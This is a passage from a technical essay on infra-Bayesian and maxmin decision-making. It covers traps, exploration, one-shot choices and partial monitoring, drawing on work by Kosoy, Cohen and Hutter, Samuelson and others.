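A Bayesian agent doesn't learn the risky machine's chance of breaking either. If it considers every chance from 0 to 0.2 equally likely, it uses the average, 0.1, values the machine at 0.9 and switches it on. It then sees whether the machine breaks, but it learns very little about the chance from one trial, and by then the chance no longer matters. The two agents differ only in the number they use for the unknown chance, which is 0.1 for the Bayesian and 0.2 for the maxmin agent.

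Some infra-Bayesian agents would take the risk here. Given the tight and loose laws, the optimistic algorithm from Kosoy's bandit paper would act on the tight one and switch on the risky machine in the first round, even if the true chance were 0.2. Kosoy has said that this kind of optimism, which is safe in a bandit problem, fails badly when there are traps. So the same danger can make an infra-Bayesian agent timid or reckless, depending on whether its designers put the uncertainty inside one law or spread it over several, and on which algorithm they use.

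### Why exploring anyway is no cure

When the true chance is 0.01, the reckless agent does very well, averaging 0.99 a round. But making agents explore whether or not their decision rule recommends it looks safer in a world with one risky machine than in a world with many. An agent that tries a hundred different things, each with a 1% chance of ending everything, survives with a probability of only 0.37.

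Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this worry in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still get from its current situation. This is a much weaker condition than low regret, which compares the agent with what was possible at the beginning. An agent in hell is asymptotically optimal because no available action would do better.

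Even a demand as weak as asymptotic optimality forces the agent to try everything. Suppose that in the true environment no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever, and that the agent tries some action only four times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never tries a fifth time, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up the chance to get the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries and for any computable plan, however long.

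So the agent must keep repeating every possible experiment forever, including the dangerous ones. If an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 repetitions, and that chance keeps falling toward zero as the repetitions continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, which means it is no longer able to destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

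The theorem concerns an infinite future, so an agent with a limited life might avoid destruction by luck. It also assumes that the agent treats every computable environment as possible, including ones that reward an action on the fifth try after four failures. An agent with a narrower set of hypotheses can rule out some experiments, but its safety then comes from what its designers told it rather than from exploration.

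An agent that maximises expected utility under a prior can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until it switches to 1 at some unknown round. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the switch never happens, and its discount factor is 0.9. Testing the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing it. But if the agent tests it in round 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the switch never happens is about 0.99, and another test is worth at most 0.455. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, since the alternative is ruin, though it may then miss something good forever. Bayesian agents must therefore also accept some permanent ignorance to survive, and they differ from maxmin agents in how they act under it.

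### Planning around traps

An agent could try to work out in advance which experiments are worth the risk. The best policy for a given prior includes only those experiments, but that policy is hard to find.

Without traps, a simple method called posterior sampling is good enough. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, updates its beliefs and picks again. For a short list of small hypotheses, this is computationally feasible and comes close to the best policy as γ approaches 1. With traps, as Kosoy writes in *computational complexity of rl with traps*, the method is more or less certain to walk into any trap, given enough time. No other efficient method can fully replace it unless P = NP, because finding the best policy is NP-hard even when every hypothesis is deterministic. Approximating it beyond a certain accuracy is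 also NP-hard, although the unavoidable error may shrink as the number of hypotheses grows. Traps make planning hard because any test may prevent the agent from running others, so it has to compare whole sequences of tests instead of running them in any convenient order.

In the simplest comparison, worst-case planning is no harder than ordinary planning. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study an agent that acts for a limited number of steps in one of several possible environments, which an adversary fixes at the start. They prove that deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. The ordinary problem, with a single partly hidden environment, is also PSPACE-complete. The worst-case agent may have to randomise,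 as it does in heaven and hell, where a fixed choice guarantees nothing and a coin toss guarantees one half. But with *n* environments it never needs to mix more than *n* fixed plans.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, also found that the two problems are equally hard when the environments are deterministic, since both are then NP-complete. In other cases, they found that planning for the worst case is harder. For example, if the agent sees its true state with some probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing, planning is NP-complete when it knows the probability, but PSPACE-complete when an adversary picks the probability from a list. Infra-Bayesian laws usually give Murphy more freedom than this by letting him choose again at every step, and Brice and colleagues say the exact complexity of that version of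 their problem is still open. So planning is hard for both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents, and maxmin sometimes makes it harder.

A trap does not always prevent learning. Suppose the agent in heaven and hell can also spend the first round reading a label that shows where each button leads. It gets no reward in that round and the maximum reward in every later round, so its regret is 1 − γ in both environments and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. This option makes the pair of environments learnable, although each still contains a trap.

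Kosoy observes that people often deal with dangers like this by studying them in some predictably safe way before doing anything irreversible. Her proposed "expanding safety envelope" builds on the same idea. But even checking whether a given prior allows such safe study is NP-hard, so designers can't in general test for it before they switch the agent on.

### How much of this is maxmin's fault

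Kosoy's answer is that infra-Bayesianism was meant to deal with nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, and not to solve the problem of traps. In a discussion that compared the theory with a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed to avoid traps, she called infra-Bayesianism orthogonal to that problem, "to first approximation". Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists traps and nonrealizability as separate problems and puts infra-Bayesian learning under nonrealizability only.

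The critic who invented the hot-stove story agrees with this division but is more troubled by it. He considers traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a realistic model of an intelligent agent. With some priors, AIXI repeats one action forever because the prior implies that any other would be fatal. With others, it tries everything without caution and soon destroys itself. He thinks infra-Bayesianism does nothing about this and that a solution would need a completely separate theory. Kosoy has described traps as central to the risk from AI, because an AI that corrupts its own reward signal or modifies itself harmfully has entered one.

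Kosoy is right that Bayesian agents can't learn about traps either. The heaven-and-hell proof applies to every agent, and planning is NP-hard for a Bayesian too. The inability to learn about traps is therefore no reason to prefer a Bayesian agent to an infra-Bayesian one.

But the original objection was that maxmin agents are *more* cautious than others, and the reply was that learning removes most of the difference. It often does in a bandit problem, but it removes none of the difference with the breaking machine, where the agent still forgoes 0.14 in its millionth round. Maxmin didn't create the trap, but it determines which way the agent errs. Here the agent accepts a possible loss of 0.15 a round to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. The theorems of infra-Bayesianism may be unrelated to traps, but traps still matter to how its agents behave, because an agent applies maxmin to whatever its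 model leaves open, including any traps.

This example also weakens the claim that the agent assumes the worst only of what is "unknowable". An engineer with records of a thousand machines of the same type might know quite well how likely the machine is to break. That chance is unknowable only to an agent that has no such records and won't switch the machine on. Kosoy has argued elsewhere that some optimism is probably part of rationality, since the first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions arguably couldn't be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world. A maxmin agent whose law left that possibility open would never have run those experiments.

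Designers can remove the extra caution by supplying a prior. They could replace the agent's single law for the whole range with 21 equally weighted laws that cap the chance at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.2. The agent would then value the risky machine at 0.9, as the Bayesian does, and switch it on. This is an improvement if the designers have some reason for the weights. Otherwise, 0.9 is as arbitrary as 0.8, and the agent risks destruction by acting on it.

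## Choices made only once

An agent with a dangerous machine may have a million rounds ahead but only one chance to find out whether the machine breaks. Other decisions come only once even though nothing breaks, as when a patient chooses between two operations or a government picks the site of a dam. The theorems behind Kosoy's reply imply almost nothing about such decisions.

### Long-run bounds and a single round

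A typical theorem limits total regret over *T* rounds to C√T, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. Average regret per round is then at most C/√T. If the largest possible loss in a round is 1, this bound is informative only when *T* is greater than C². With C equal to 10, the bound is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 1 after 100 rounds. After one round it is 10, so it is uninformative for a choice made only once.

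Suppose one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent gets a single pull without knowing which is which. As with heaven and hell, the agent's regret is at least one half in one of the two cases whatever it does, so no sharper theorem could guarantee less. Neither arm is a trap, though, because an agent that got 0 would switch if it had a second pull.

Theorems about learnable classes describe what happens as γ approaches 1 and the weight of any single round goes to zero. If no action does lasting harm, a policy that learns the class will still learn it when its first move is replaced with any other, so the theorems place no restriction on the first move.

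A critic made a similar point in an online discussion of an early version of Kosoy's research agenda. The critic accepted long-run optimality as a goal for bounded problems but not for steering a civilisation, because people can't have several nuclear wars and compare the results. The critic's example was posterior sampling, where the agent acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs. If the agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would wipe out other destructive technology, it has a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period. If its beliefs don't change, a war is more likely than not within 14 periods. The critic would rather give the agent a good prior and have it maximise expected utility, without requiring a guarantee across many environments.

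Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably drop the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, though she only sketched how. Her main answer was that if an agent succeeds because its prior happens to suit our world, its success is still unexplained. If an agent's prior makes it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell, the agent will never lift the arm and never learn otherwise. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia. She thinks a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents do well in most environments, and regret bounds are a way to express that. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* went further, claiming that any reasonable learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. The critic answered that evolution selected a prior that worked from among many, but agreed that we need to explain why any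 simple prior works in our universe.

I think each of them is right about a different question.

Kosoy's arguments are about what makes an agent intelligent, while the critic asks whether to trust it with a decision that nobody can repeat. Kosoy's agenda gives the possibility of one-shot success or failure as a reason to want mathematical proofs, since there would be little experience to go on. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, treats failure on the first really dangerous try as fatal. A proof that regret vanishes in the long run does not show that this try will go well.

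### One bet or a hundred

Perhaps a single choice calls for a more cautious rule, because luck has no time to even out. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson called a version of this idea a fallacy. He had offered some lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets, since he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* reports that a hundred of these bets win $5,000 on average and lose money overall only about once in 2,300 times.

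Samuelson objected that the possible loss had also grown, from $100 to $10,000. He proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, that person must refuse the series too. Suppose the colleague has already taken 99 bets. By assumption he would refuse one more, however the 99 turned out, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson advised him to divide the risk instead of adding to it, by asking for a hundred bets of $2 against $1.

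With some utility functions, a series of bets calls for more caution than a single bet. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the single bet is worth taking for anyone with more than $200. A series of two requires about $248, and a series of a hundred requires more than $10,000, because anyone with less could be ruined. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, also finds thresholds that rise with the number of bets. But Samuelson noted that a person who rejects a single bet might sensibly accept a long series if single bets became acceptable at higher wealth, and Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory.

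Stefánsson's reply challenges a dominance principle that the proof needs. Under this principle, a person who would rather not add another bet, whatever the earlier ones bring, must prefer the smaller package in advance. But a second bet can make up for a loss on the first, so a package of two loses money only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single bet. Someone who cares about the riskiness of the whole package therefore has a reason to reject the principle, so Stefánsson concludes that the argument begs the question against people who think risk aversion can be rational.

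Samuelson's colleague wanted repetition to average out chance, whereas Kosoy's reply relies on it for learning, and this difference matters more for a maxmin agent. Samuelson ruled out learning, since his colleague had to commit to all hundred tosses and couldn't discover whether the coin was biased.

Without learning, repetition does not make worst-case reasoning less pessimistic. For the urn with between 30 and 90 red balls, a bet pays 0.9 for red and 0.3 for black, and the alternative is a sure 0.5. If the agent must accept or refuse a thousand draws together, with the ball replaced each time, the worst-case expected total is 480 against a sure 500, so it refuses, as it would refuse a single draw.

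Suppose the agent can stop whenever it likes and considers two laws, one guaranteeing at least 30 red balls and the other at least 60. For a single draw, it bets only if it gives the second law a weight above 11%. For a thousand draws, it can bet on the first hundred and continue only if at least 45 come up red. This risks about 2 for a possible gain of about 160, so a weight of just over 1% is enough. A single choice is harder because the agent can't run this test first.

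### When the worst case is a good guide

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed conditions under which worst-case reasoning is appropriate even when there is no chance to learn. Suppose a town can release an engineered microbe to clear its lake of algae, but nobody could remove the microbe afterwards. Leaving the lake alone is worth 0.7. Releasing the microbe is worth 0.8 if all goes well and 0 if it kills the fish the town depends on.

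John Rawls gave the best-known conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. First, the chooser must have reason to distrust any estimate of probabilities. The town meets this condition if nobody has released a comparable microbe. Second, the chooser must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures. The town roughly meets this condition, since it lives well enough with the algae. Third, the other options must have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept, such as losing the fish.

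Stephen Gardiner adopted these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the outcomes must be realistic. The danger to the lake qualifies if related microbes are known to produce a toxin that kills fish, but a bare conjecture that the microbe will wipe out humanity does not. Without this condition, an imagined catastrophe from leaving the algae alone would count just as much.

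Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that the rule usually makes regulation worse, but may be attractive in four situations. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it matters, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing. The third is a distribution with "fat tails", where extreme harms are unusually probable, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty. In the last two, he worries about precautions that are very costly or give up very large gains. The town's precaution gives up at most 0.1, but it would give up much more if the microbe might also end a chronic disease.

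A small change to the example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose the algae are slowly poisoning the town, so that leaving the lake alone is worth only 0.2. A maxmin agent still leaves it alone, because 0.2 is more than 0. But Rawls's second condition now fails, and releasing the microbe has the higher expected value unless the chance of killing the fish is above 75%. In the original example, that threshold was 12.5%. If a successful release in the original example were worth only 0.72, the threshold would be under 3%, and maximizing expected value under most plausible priors would also mean leaving the lake alone.

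These conditions concern the quality of the evidence and the size of the stakes, and none of them requires the choice to be unique. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't check them before it takes the minimum within a law, but its designers could check them when they decide which uncertainties to leave to Murphy and which outcomes a law should exclude as unrealistic.

### Choosing from a fixed record

The best-studied kind of single commitment is offline learning, in which an agent chooses a policy from a fixed body of data and can't collect any more. Suppose a hospital must settle on one treatment for all its future patients. Its doctors have tried treatment A a thousand times, and it worked in 60% of cases. They have tried each of fifty other treatments only four times. If each of the fifty works half the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them worked all four times. A neutral rule,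 which compares treatments by their recorded averages, would choose that one over A.

Before comparing treatments, a pessimistic rule subtracts from each success rate a margin of error that shrinks as the number of trials grows. With a margin of 1/√n for *n* trials, treatment A scores about 0.57 and a treatment that succeeded in all four of its trials scores 0.5, so the hospital keeps A. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) proved that, in problems with sequences of decisions, a pessimistic algorithm does well as long as the data cover what the best policy would do, even if they cover everything else poorly.

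*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) complicates this apparent case for pessimism. For bandit problems with a fixed record, it compares rules that subtract a margin, ignore it or add it. All three kinds are minimax optimal, meaning their worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve, but they do badly in different cases. Suppose the hospital's only alternative to A works 90% of the time, and doctors have tried it four times. The pessimistic rule can never choose it, because even four successes in four tries would score only 0.5, so the rule loses 0.3 per patient. The neutral rule chooses it about 95% of the time.

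Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is best in every problem. They could justify pessimism only by adding a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the record. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the people who made the record were already choosing well, because the best option is then likely to be well documented. It is much weaker if they avoided a good option out of habit.

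More recent work applies pessimism to language models. A common method has a model write *N* answers to a question and picks the one scored highest by a second model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this method can fail when *N* is large, because a larger set of answers tends to include some whose scores are mistakenly high. The hospital makes the same error when it picks the luckiest of fifty treatments. The paper's pessimistic alternative limits how far high scores can pull the choice away from what the first model would normally write, and its performance doesn't decline as *N* grows.

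The margin in these methods covers sampling error, which shrinks with more data, while Murphy controls whatever a law leaves open, no matter how much data there is. Kosoy's optimistic bandit algorithm relies on later pulls to expose its mistakes. When the data are fixed and the choice is made only once, there are no later pulls, and the algorithm would tend to favour treatments that hardly anyone has tested.

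### Practising before the only try

Few choices are wholly without precedent, and this is the best answer Kosoy's defenders have. An agent can learn from similar cases, simulations or computation before it acts. *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It had therefore practised extensively before its first game against anyone else.

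Another researcher argued to Kosoy that agents who learn by reasoning get many mental tries before their first physical one. Kosoy objected that an agent still needs some training to learn the rules of chess. The researcher agreed, but said the agent needs only enough training to learn the rules and can then improve by thinking.

Kosoy has sketched an agent that learns in this way, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can run programs on a computer. Suppose it learns from a few observations that part of its world behaves like a short program, but the program runs too slowly to help with decisions. In its free time, the agent discovers that a much longer program gives the same answers faster. Learning the longer program directly would have taken many observations, but by combining a few observations with computation, the agent gets the same benefit before it acts.

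This works only if what the agent learns from practice also holds in the real case. Take the earlier machine that may permanently break everything, with an unknown chance between 0 and 0.2. Suppose engineers switch on 300 copies elsewhere and none breaks. If each had a 1% chance of breaking, all 300 would survive only about 5% of the time. An agent whose law gives every machine the same chance of breaking can reasonably treat 1% as a cap. The risky machine is then worth at least 0.99, against 0.85 for the safe one, so the agent switches it on. But if the law allows each machine its own chance anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the tests don't lower the cap for the agent's machine, because Murphy can leave the copies intact and still break that machine with probability 0.2.

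The agent needs a law that limits how much the real case can differ from the practice cases, but for some stakes the limit can be quite loose. For example, the risky machine is still at least as good as the safe one even if the law allows the agent's machine to be up to 14 percentage points more likely to break than the copies. In Go, the rules are the same in practice and in a match, but a simulated patient may lack the organ that a new drug damages. Past comparisons between simulations and real patients can help, but only if the agent also assumes that the new drug is like the old ones.

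Kosoy has suggested that humanity avoids traps partly through this kind of transfer. Each generation learns from earlier ones, and knowledge from one "layer of reality" lets people explore the next safely. On this view, people knew enough to see that nuclear war was a bad idea without having to test it. Kosoy conceded that it isn't clear whether this amounts to more than assuming that the prior is learnable. The critic who raised the problem of steering a civilisation doubted that our world is so safe to explore, and pointed to CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a danger people escaped by thinking and not just by learning. Kosoy replied that, as far as she knew, people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was apparent, and waiting for damage isn't possible with a risk that people must handle correctly the first time.

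## Consequences that are never observed

Waiting for damage before acting works only if whoever is choosing eventually sees the damage. This can fail in three ways. The reward may not affect anything the agent observes. The outcome may arrive after the agent's horizon, as when a container of nuclear waste leaks a century after the engineer who chose it retired. Or the agent may never see the outcome of the option it didn't take, just as a surgeon never sees how a patient would have fared after a different operation.

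For an agent that keeps choosing, not seeing the outcome of the option it rejected is usually the mildest problem. This happens in every bandit, where the agent sees only the result of the arm it pulls, but it can pull the other arm later. The problem becomes serious when the cases differ in ways that influenced the choice, because even unlimited records may then only narrow the difference between two options to a range.

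### A reward that leaves no trace

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which neither repetition nor reversibility helps the agent learn. In one version, the agent pulls one of two levers in every round. In the first possible world, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent sees the same blank screen whichever lever it pulls and whichever world it is in.

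The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. As with heaven and hell, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half for every γ. Here the regret arises because the agent never learns which lever to pull, even though it could change levers at any time, whereas in heaven and hell it learned the truth too late to use it.

Ruling out traps is therefore not enough to make a problem learnable. The theorems behind Kosoy's reply exclude this case by assumption.

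Many agents care about things they don't perceive. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa whom she will probably never hear about. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the general problem "value ontology" and lists it separately from traps and nonrealizability.

One workaround is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen. If the agent thinks the two lever worlds are equally likely, each lever then has a perceived reward of 0.5. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, but the agent's regret drops from 0.5 to zero because its informed rival must now also treat the levers as equally good. Kosoy objects that this averages over possible worlds, while a learning guarantee is supposed to hold in the world the agent is actually in. She adds that different agents observe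 different things, so if utilities are defined only over observations, we can't even say that two agents want the same outcome.

### How much the agent needs to see

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes partial monitoring as a repeated game. In each round the learner picks an action while an opponent picks an outcome, and together these determine a loss from 0 to 1 and a signal. The learner knows how both are determined but sees only the signal. Its regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

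The minimax regret of a game is the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve. In games with finitely many actions and outcomes, it can grow in only four ways. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed the proof of this and illustrated it with a spam filter. The filter incurs a loss of 1 whenever it files an email wrongly, but it gets no feedback on its filing. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of *c* and reveals whether the email was spam. The value of *c* determines which of the four ways the minimax regret grows.

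| Class | Spam filter | Growth of minimax regret | Rounds needed to cut average regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Asking is free | 0 | None |
| Easy | Asking costs at most 1/2 | √T, up to logarithms | About 100 times as many |
| Hard | Asking costs more than 1/2 | T^(2/3) | About 1,000 times as many |
| Hopeless | The filter can't ask | T | No number is enough |

If the filter can't ask, it gets the same signal whatever happens, so the emails can't affect its behaviour. Suppose it labels an expected share *p* of the T emails as spam. On average, it misfiles (1 − *p*)T emails if all of them are spam and *p*T if none are. In each case, always giving the same correct answer would misfile none, so these are also the filter's expected regrets. They add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2, and no filter can guarantee less. A filter that tosses a coin for each email achieves this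 bound, because its expected regret is at most T/2 on any sequence. For a million emails, the worst case is 500,000 expected mistakes.

A game with the same pattern of losses as the hopeless spam filter becomes easy if one action reveals the outcome. In an example that Antos and colleagues discuss, a grower must either sell each apple or taste it, and loses 1 by selling a rotten apple or tasting a healthy one. Selling an apple reveals nothing, but tasting it reveals whether it was rotten. With this information, regret grows roughly as √T.

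Whether a game is easy or hard depends on how much extra loss the learner must accept to get information when it needs it. If asking for a label loses 0.3 and about 30% of emails are spam, then answering "not spam" also loses about 0.3 per email, so the filter can investigate with almost no extra loss. If asking loses 0.8, the filter has to decide between its two guesses when about half the emails are spam. Each guess then loses about 0.5, so every label adds an extra loss of about 0.3. With *m* labels, the filter's estimate of the share of spam is off by roughly 1/√m, which may add a loss of about T/√m over T emails. This is similar in size to the extra loss from asking for labels when *m* is around T^(2/3), or 10,000 labels for a million emails. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) similarly says that the learner loses little to get information in easy games,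 loses a lot in hard games, and can't get it in hopeless games.

The exact condition for escaping the hopeless class concerns differences between losses. For any two actions *a* and *b* that may compete for best, there must be a function *v* of actions and signals such that, for every outcome *i*,

sum over actions *c* of *v*(*c*, signal from *c* when the outcome is *i*) = loss of *a* under *i* − loss of *b* under *i*

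If such a function exists, a learner that tries every action now and then can estimate which of the two is better. In the hopeless spam filter, the signal never varies, so the left side is the same number for both outcomes. The right side is −1 for one outcome and +1 for the other, so no such function exists.

This makes one premise of Kosoy's reply seem stronger than necessary. An agent can learn to choose well without ever seeing its reward if the signals from its actions together reveal which action is better. A hidden loss that is the same for every action doesn't affect which one is better, because it cancels when the actions are compared.

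The result doesn't transfer directly to infra-Bayesian agents, since its opponent fixes the outcomes in advance, while Murphy can react to what the agent has done. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes beyond these small games to games with finitely many actions whose losses depend linearly on unknown quantities, and leaves a full classification for continuous actions open. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives corresponding regret rates when an adversary chooses the losses.

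Researchers mostly don't study hopeless games. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) excludes them as "not interesting from an algorithm design perspective", which is reasonable, since no algorithm can make the average regret vanish under the usual definition. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions another definition, which in hopeless games compares the learner with an objective it can achieve. Regret relative to a law is similar. If a law lets Murphy decide whether each email is spam, a filter that tosses coins has zero regret, although it may misfile half the email.

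### Rewards that the agent can check

Kosoy responds to the lever example by restricting what an agent may care about. Alice can't see the person she helps, but somebody could measure that person's health. Kosoy contrasts this with valuing a being whose existence makes no difference to anything anyone could observe. In her proposal, the reward depends on the state of the world, and two states count as different only if some course of action would produce different observations in them. She proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the time the experiment began.

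The experiment may do harm. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but opening the shutter sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually can't see what it values.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for a simpler setting, in which the agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know what the state is worth. For example, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by colour, but has to find out which metal is heavier. The algorithm is posterior sampling, except that the agent also runs an experiment between periods of ordinary action to estimate the reward. The algorithm's Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

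The proof assumes that there are no traps, and Kosoy left the case where the agent can't see its full state for later work. It also covers only an ordinary Bayesian agent with a prior over complete environments. Under a law, Murphy might let the paperclips form properly whenever the agent opens the shutter and spoil them whenever the shutter stays closed. To rule this out, the agent would need a law that ties the two situations together.

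Outcomes that occur after the agent stops observing are harder still. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what happens to the client after the robot is destroyed. If all the robot's observations from then on are the same blank, Kosoy's definition treats them as one state with one fixed reward, whether or not the client lives. One could pretend that the robot goes on watching as a ghost, but Kosoy considers this fragile. One could also allow unobservable rewards and maximise expected utility under a prior, which handles the bodyguard case easily but gives up any guarantee of learning.

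Kosoy prefers to let the robot rely on an adviser who knows what such outcomes are worth. In related work, she proved a regret bound for an agent that never sees its reward but can hand decisions to an adviser who does. She thought it plausible that a similar bound holds for rewards after the agent's destruction, but left the proof to future work. For the waste container, earlier engineers' records could serve as the adviser, if anyone has stored similar waste for long enough.

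### Assuming the worst about what stays hidden

A maxmin agent can replace each hidden reward with the lowest value that its law allows. This replacement is a known function of what the agent sees, so the learning theorems apply again, but their guarantees are only for the pessimistic replacement.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that works this way. In their tasks, a monitor, such as a human supervisor or a sensor, sometimes reveals the reward and sometimes doesn't. If there is even one reward that the monitor never reveals, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy. They therefore aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake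 or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It learns to go up, even if the treasure is on the left.

If the agent were pessimistic from the start, it would avoid actions whose rewards it could have discovered. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for trying to observe rewards, and assumes the worst only about rewards it still hasn't seen. The theoretical learning time is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a monitor that works 5% of the time can slow learning about twentyfold compared with one that always works.

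In one test, the agent crossed a grid in which some squares had a reward of −10 that it could never see. It learned to avoid them, while an older algorithm kept its random initial guesses about these squares and went on visiting them. The test shows that the method works as its designers intended. It is weak evidence that pessimism improves results, because the designers gave those squares the lowest reward in the game, and the agent would have avoided them just as firmly if the unseen reward had been high.

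Suppose that in every round Alice can donate to a local charity, whose work she sees and values at 0.5, or to a distant one, whose value lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9 but whose results she can never observe. If she follows maxmin, she compares 0.5 with the worst case, 0.2, and donates locally forever, which may forgo up to 0.4 a round. If she is a Bayesian who considers every value in the range equally likely, she compares 0.5 with the average, 0.55, and donates to the distant charity forever, which may lose up to 0.3 a round.

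The Bayesian avoids the pessimism here but still doesn't know how well the distant charity works. Another Bayesian whose prior averages 0.45 would give locally, and because their choices depend only on their priors, the two could compare records for a million rounds without either having a reason to change. A prior based on evidence, such as trials of similar charities, is worth following, but a maxmin agent can use the same trials to narrow its range. If they show that the distant charity achieves at least 0.52, the maxmin agent also switches to it.

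### When an imperfect test teaches nothing

A cautious agent sometimes fails to learn even when evidence is available. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) studies a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. In its main example, each person either has a disease or is healthy, the share of people who are ill is unknown, and doctors see only the results of a test with known error rates.

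The agent begins in near-ignorance. It has a set of priors over the share of people who are ill, broad enough that the probability that the next person is ill could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that was fully ignorant about everything could never learn from data, but near-ignorance partly constrains the answers to some other questions, so learning is sometimes possible. In a standard version called the imprecise Dirichlet model, with a common setting, an agent that has a perfect test and finds ten healthy people in a row can lower its highest probability that the next person is ill from 1 to about 0.17.

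If the test is imperfect, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many people the doctors test. The theorem requires that the priors leave the quantity of interest completely open, and that the probability of the observed data varies continuously with the unknown share and is never zero. Any test that can err in both directions meets the second requirement, even if it errs only once in a billion uses.

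The proof relies on the most extreme priors in the set. Suppose the test is wrong 1% of the time and ten people in a row test negative. If everyone is ill, the probability of this is 0.01^10, or 10^−20, which is small but not zero. A prior might give a probability of 1 − 10^−30 to practically everyone being ill. After the ten negative results, the odds under this prior are still about ten billion to one that practically everyone is ill. More negative results would overturn this prior, but the set contains more extreme ones, so after any amount of data, some prior still makes it almost certain that everyone is ill, and another that everyone is healthy. A perfect test prevents this in the standard model, because finding a single healthy person reduces the probability that everyone is ill to exactly zero.

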